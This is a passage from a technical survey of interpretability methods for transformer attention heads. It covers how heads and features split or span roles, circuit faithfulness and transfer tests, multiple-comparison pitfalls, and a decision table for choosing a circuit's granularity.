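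Parameter decomposition divides attention most finely, because it splits the attention score itself. The evidence so far comes from a model with 67 million parameters, and the detailed study of attention focuses mostly on one of its layers.

### One job split into many features

An SAE has to split a broad job such as induction into many narrow features, because each feature has only one direction. To copy any token in a large vocabulary, an induction head reads and writes many directions, so its OV circuit has high rank.

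Kissane and colleagues measured the extent of this splitting in the two-layer model. They found 586 features that came mostly from induction head 1.6, and 450 of them behaved like induction for a particular token. Of 500 features to which this head contributed little, only three behaved this way.

A circuit built from such features can make one mechanism look like several, which is the opposite of the problem with heads. An analyst who compares a prompt about a blackboard with one about Harry Potter would find different nodes and could easily conclude that the model uses different mechanisms. Grouping features by head would help in this case, but it would bring back the original problem whenever a head has several roles.

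Luger and colleagues point out that multi-token transcoders and Lorsa split jobs in the same way, because their units also write one direction each. They expect an ideal method to divide the line-width head into three features but keep the answer-selection head as a single high-rank feature. Telling the two cases apart is hard. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by the heads they use, they expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between one job and another.

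Parameter decomposition avoids one form of splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method up to four times as much capacity, it didn't use more pieces, whereas transcoders trained on the same model's MLPs kept producing narrower features. But a rank-one piece can't hold a whole high-rank function. For attention to punctuation and line breaks, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists 17 value pieces that tend to be active with the one key piece. The researchers have a method for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely used it.

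### Features that span several heads

All four methods have produced units that span several heads. In the two-layer model, for instance, one SAE feature is active in questions that start with "Which". Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variation in its activity, and together they mostly carry information from the word "Which".

Luger and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which requires the behaviour to be hard to interpret in any one head. In May 2026 they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The heads that break lines in Claude Haiku 3.5 don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself even though they work as a group. The three "Which" heads may be similar, with each one doing part of a simple job that an analyst could recognise without the others.

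The previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues described in Goodfire's model is the best candidate among these results for a computation shared by several heads. They ablated the query pieces one at a time, and only one ablation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between that query piece and the matching key piece had the same effect in every head that had attended to those tokens at all strongly, which is good evidence that the heads share this piece of computation.

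I would still not count it as a confirmed example, because an analyst could recognise head 1.1 as a previous-token head without looking at any other head.

The heads also have more in common in where they attend than in what they copy, since they mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to. Both pieces are active at nearly every token and may be little more than a constant preference for nearby text that many heads can use.

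Features may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the values of two layers, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. But they had picked those layers because both contain clear induction heads, so some of the reduction could come from the two layers doing the same job.

There is also a case for keeping heads separate. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of a model that links images with text, uses a separate encoder for each head. It argues that a shared encoder, under pressure to use few features, can merge a shape that one head detects with a word that another detects. Separate encoders prevent this and can still find several roles inside one head. But this argument depends on different heads doing different jobs, and separate encoders would split up any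 role that spans several heads.

### Splitting one head into several

The test that Luger and colleagues proposed for the line-width head, rebuilding it from three simpler heads, requires finding weights for which

$$h \approx h_{\text{years}} + h_{\text{words}} + h_{\text{newlines}}$$

Besides getting a good match, the researchers would have to check that each new head handles only one behaviour, because three heads that each did a third of every job would also add up correctly.

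The softmax makes an exact match difficult when two roles are active at the same token. Suppose the two roles give equally high attention scores to different earlier tokens. The original head gives each of those tokens about 0.5 of its attention, but two separate heads could each give their token nearly 1, which would roughly double both contributions. This should rarely matter for the line-width head, because its three behaviours start from different kinds of token. That makes it a good first case, but success there wouldn't show that the method works for heads whose roles are active at the same token.

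No one seems to have published an attempt since. Parameter decomposition comes close, because it separates two behaviours of head 1.1. But its pieces span all the heads in the layer, and the researchers didn't rebuild head 1.1 from simpler heads.

In an earlier, more ambitious project, Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate a whole attention layer, with a penalty that favoured low-rank heads. Some of the new heads did induction, and others handled specific associations between tokens, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers blamed difficulties with training and thought the approach could probably be made to work. Splitting a single head whose behaviours are already known would be a much smaller problem, and it would be easier to tell whether a failure came from the training or the idea.

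## Testing a finer circuit and choosing the granularity

Splitting heads by position, input, direction or feature gives a circuit more and smaller parts. Such a circuit can often match the model while keeping less of it, as Haklay and colleagues found when they split heads by token position. But this doesn't show that the split separated two roles, which requires a test that a pointless split would fail.

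### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The result of a faithfulness test depends on what researchers count as outside the circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues compare two answers. Let $C$ be the set of selected edges:

- In edge-level evaluation, the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries its normal activation only if that edge is in $C$. Every other edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt.
- In source-level evaluation, the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries its normal activation if *any* edge that starts at $u$ is in $C$. Selecting one of a head's outgoing edges therefore restores all of them.

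Suppose a docstring circuit includes the edge from head 1.4 to the query of head 3.0, which uses the induction result, but leaves out the edge to the value input of head 2.0, which carries the previous name. Source-level evaluation keeps both edges, so the circuit's score also reflects a role of head 1.4 that the diagram doesn't show.

Edge-level evaluation cuts the edge from head 1.4 to head 2.0, but this separates head 1.4's two roles only because different heads read their results. The edge to head 3.0 still carries everything that head 1.4 writes, at every position. If one later head read both results, the analyst would have to split the node to test the roles separately.

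The two scores can differ greatly. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions (four ranges of token frequency and a mixed control). In Pythia-1.4B, these shared edges gave the right token about 12% of the time at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. The complete Pythia-1.4B circuits averaged only 88% at edge level, so the looser source-level test made an incomplete circuit look better than a complete one. The researchers report these differences only for the shared edges, so 85 points isn't an estimate of how much a typical published score is inflated.

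Edge-level scores aren't always lower. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, ablating edges gave the IOI circuit a substantially higher score than ablating nodes. That test measured the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, which can exceed 100%, while the Pythia test measured accuracy. The paper recommends testing a circuit at the level of detail its researchers specified, ablating edges if the circuit is made of edges and treating positions separately if it names positions. It also recommends looking at individual prompts. The IOI circuit matched the model well on average but not on many single prompts, and a role that is active on only some prompts could be one reason for this.

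### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

An analyst who finds different circuits for two kinds of prompt might conclude that the model handles them differently, or that a head in both circuits has two roles. A cross-condition transfer test can check this:

1. Extract a circuit from each kind of prompt, several times, with fresh prompts each time.
2. Test every circuit at edge level on new prompts of both kinds.
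3. Compare the loss of accuracy on the other kind of prompt with the loss between repeated extractions from the same kind.

If the circuits work equally well on both kinds, their different edges are no evidence of different mechanisms.

The Pythia circuits mostly kept their accuracy when moved to another frequency range. Averaged over conditions, accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points in each of the five models. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different ranges shared on average 37% of all the edges found in either one. Two circuits from the same range shared only 39%, so most of the variation in edges came from the extraction.

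One large difference doesn't show in this average. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer tokens scored 92% on common tokens, while circuits from common tokens scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-token circuits being larger and containing most of the common-token circuits' edges. That explanation fits a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, where the rare-token circuits weren't consistently larger and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

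They also calculated how well the edges outside the shared core transfer:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean accuracy gained on the other conditions}}{\text{accuracy gained on the circuit's own condition}}$$

A value of 1 means the extra edges help equally in every condition, and a value near 0 means they help only in the condition where ACDC found them. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The paper describes the extra edges as those found in only one condition. But the gains match the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, so the test seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those it shares with the circuits for some other conditions. Some of the transfer is therefore unsurprising, and the accuracy of whole circuits is better evidence.

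Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should find an earlier copy of the last token and give the token that followed it, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers damaged the memorised answers but not copying.

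ACDC circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly in these six models. Between rules, the transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other. This result is a good positive control for mechanisms that use different components.

This result doesn't show that the transfer test would detect two roles in one head. If head 1.4 did previous-token copying on one set of prompts and induction on another, the circuits for the two sets could contain the same edges, kept at every position. Each circuit would then transfer perfectly to the other set, even though the head did different jobs. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to connections between whole components. In a follow-up check of their scores by position, they found only slight differences between frequency ranges, but they don't treat this check as a substitute for position-aware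 circuits.

### Two IOI circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that do the same task. They trained a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small to do the IOI task, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. Each circuit preferred the right name on every prompt with all edges outside it set to zero. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96.

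Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task coexist in the normal model, but I think their figures leave room for doubt. Deleting the first circuit from the model leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it doesn't make up for the loss of the first when the rest of the model is running. The search also optimized each circuit for correct answers, so a circuit, like a trained direction, may use a route that the model normally doesn't.

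Under either reading, an analyst shouldn't treat one circuit as the only possible explanation of a behaviour. If a head has different connections in two circuits that could explain the same behaviour, this isn't evidence that it has two roles.

### Models with a known computation

Researchers can avoid these doubts by studying a model whose computation they already know, such as either of the two compiled transformers in the ACDC experiments. One of these calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* used it to show that even a known program doesn't determine a single right circuit.

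The program needs only position information from the edge between the input and the model's one active attention head, and this information is the same on every prompt. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. ACDC had seemed to fail on this model with resample ablation because Conmy and colleagues scored its result against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When the reference circuit matched the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

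An analyst who compares a coarse circuit with a finer one should use the same ablation, prompts and measure for both. Otherwise the finer circuit may score differently because the test changed.

Compiled models like this one don't show how training divides work between heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies this division in transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden processes. Correct prediction requires a separate update for each process, or factor, and the model represents the factors in orthogonal subspaces. Researchers therefore know what the attention layer has to compute, but not which heads will do it.

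Let $P_f$ be the projection onto the subspace for factor $f$. In the notation of the background section, the layer's update to that factor at position $i$ is

$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, P_f\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x_j .$$

The task constrains only the sum over heads $h$. For example, suppose two heads read from two earlier tokens. Head 1 gives them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Factor A needs weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which head 1 can supply alone. Factor B needs 0.5 and 0.5, which the model can get by adding half of each head's pattern.

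Head 1 then contributes to both factors, and factor B depends on both heads. Neither head's attention pattern looks like the even weighting that computing B requires. Splitting head 1 by output direction would separate its contributions to A and B, but the analyst would still have to combine part of head 1 with part of head 2 to see how the model computes B.

In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to serve one factor, and some contributed to several. How the factors were divided among heads depended on the statistics of the hidden processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, combines attention patterns with what the heads write to recover the total effect on each factor, even when no single head's pattern makes sense.

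This suggests that a head is a sound unit when it serves only one factor and no other head supplies part of the same update. The analyst should split a head that serves several factors and group heads that share one update. Both problems can occur at once, as in the invented example. These conditions are hard to check in natural language because nobody has a list of the factors.

The previous-token heads that Bushnaq and colleagues studied may be better treated as a group. They share part of their query weights, but the subspaces they read from recent tokens overlap about as little as random ones would. Each head can read only a small part of a token's vector, so together they can copy more of it than one head could. Splitting each head further would divide this one job into more pieces.

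### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani propose two measures for comparing levels of detail. Consistency is how much of the circuit for one prompt recurs across other prompts of the same task. Specificity is how much more a task suffers from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the circuits of other tasks. They kept the top-scoring 10% of units for each prompt, then defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With scores from EAP-IG, the results were:

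| Units | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

The coarse circuits were stable across prompts but nearly interchangeable between tasks, while the fine ones were specific to a task but changed from prompt to prompt. In one model, the researchers also tried SAE features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. A finer circuit can therefore be more specific to a task but no longer give a stable description of it.

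This is limited evidence about heads because the finer units were neurons inside MLPs, not parts of heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one attended mostly to the start token, and the other two attended to relevant tokens in every task. Ablating the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy on IOI, which isn't surprising for a task that depends heavily on attention heads.

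The specificity test would work well on a split head, though. The analyst would ablate each part on prompts for both of the head's suspected jobs. If ablating either part harms both jobs about equally, the split hasn't separated them.

### More parts mean more chance fits

Finer nodes also make chance findings more likely, because the analyst has more candidates to test. The table shows how quickly the number of candidates grows in GPT-2 small. The last two columns assume that none of the candidates matters and that the analyst runs a significance test on each.

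| Candidates | Number | Expected false positives at the 5% level | Threshold after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 144 | 7 | 0.00035 |
| Query, key and value inputs | 432 | 22 | 0.00012 |
| The same inputs at 15 token positions | 6,480 | 324 | 0.0000077 |
| Output directions, 64 per head | 9,216 | 461 | 0.0000054 |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Ranking the candidates instead of testing them doesn't avoid the problem, because the highest of 144 random scores is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 9,216 is about 3.8. The last row understates the problem for trained directions, because training can search every direction in a head's output space, not just 64 fixed ones.

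*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The researchers had deliberately run thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The AI paper gives a similar demonstration using a language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing, several directions in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at an uncorrected 5% significance level.

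A correction for multiple tests removes that kind of error, but it can't catch a wrong explanation of a real effect. In the same random model, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of a review better than chance, because even random weights pass along some information about the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the analysis on a randomised version of the network and checking whether the trained model gives a clearly stronger result. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with random MLP weights shows why this check matters for trained directions.

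Testing on new prompts catches splits that fit quirks of the original ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 prompts to extract each circuit, 225 others to test it, and a third set to choose the ACDC threshold. New prompts from the same template may share its quirks, so the analyst should hold out some templates too. Passing these tests still doesn't prove that the model uses the part, since the misleading MLP direction in the IOI study kept its effect on new names and templates.

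A random baseline shows what a split of the same size would achieve by chance. Each Pythia circuit beat 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, but this baseline was easy to beat because the random edges didn't have to form a path from the input to the output. Li and Subramani used a closer match, with the same number of heads and of MLP blocks or neurons as the circuit. For a split head, the natural baseline is a random set of directions from the same head, with as many directions as the proposed role contains. Activations may vary very little along many of a head's directions, so it helps to match the amount of variation too.

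### When whole heads are enough

Studying whole heads takes less compute than studying their parts. Even with whole components and pooled positions, the Pythia extraction took about 736 GPU-hours. Whole heads are also a sensible choice when the analyst is deciding something about whole heads, such as which ones to remove or replace.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced a decision of this kind in *HydraHead*. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size, but it is worse at retrieving exact details. *HydraHead* uses patching methods to find the heads in Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieval, keeps standard attention for those, and gives the others linear attention.

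Tan and colleagues had to choose either linear or standard attention for each head, so they didn't need to know everything the head did. After further training, their model with seven linear heads for every standard one did about as well on long texts as a model with linear attention throughout three of every four layers. This isn't evidence that each head had only one role, because the further training could have repaired other roles or moved them elsewhere in the model.

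A whole head is also a reasonable unit when splitting it doesn't change the answer, as with the verb-agreement head in Pythia-1B, as long as its label includes the task it applies to.

### A decision table

It makes sense to start with whole heads and split one only when there is a specific reason to. The table lists the most common reasons. The checks should use prompts that weren't used to choose the split.

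| Symptom | Split to try | Check that would refute it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head matters at two different tokens | By token position | On short test prompts, the head follows the same rule at both tokens | The positions or spans, and the signed effect at each |
| A head matters, but it isn't clear whether it uses information to choose a token or copies it | Into query, key and value | The effects change greatly when the other inputs are also patched | Separate and joint effects, and the attention pattern used |
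| A head seems to do two jobs at the same token | By direction | Removing either part harms both jobs, or random directions from the head do as well | How the directions were found, their effects on both jobs, and the whole-head effect |
| A head's effect changes sign between prompts at the same token | By type of prompt, then by direction | The change disappears on new prompts, or one rule predicts both signs | The effect for each type of prompt, not just the average |
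| No single head explains the behaviour | Into features that can span heads, or a group of heads | One head reproduces the behaviour alone, or the features reconstruct the output poorly | Each head's share and the reconstruction error |
| Two sets of prompts give different circuits | None until after a transfer test | The circuits work equally well on both sets | Accuracy in both directions, and the variation between repeated extractions |
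| One role explains the head on the task and on a broad sample of text | None | A new sample shows an unrelated behaviour that affects the output | The text tested and the share of the head's effect explained |
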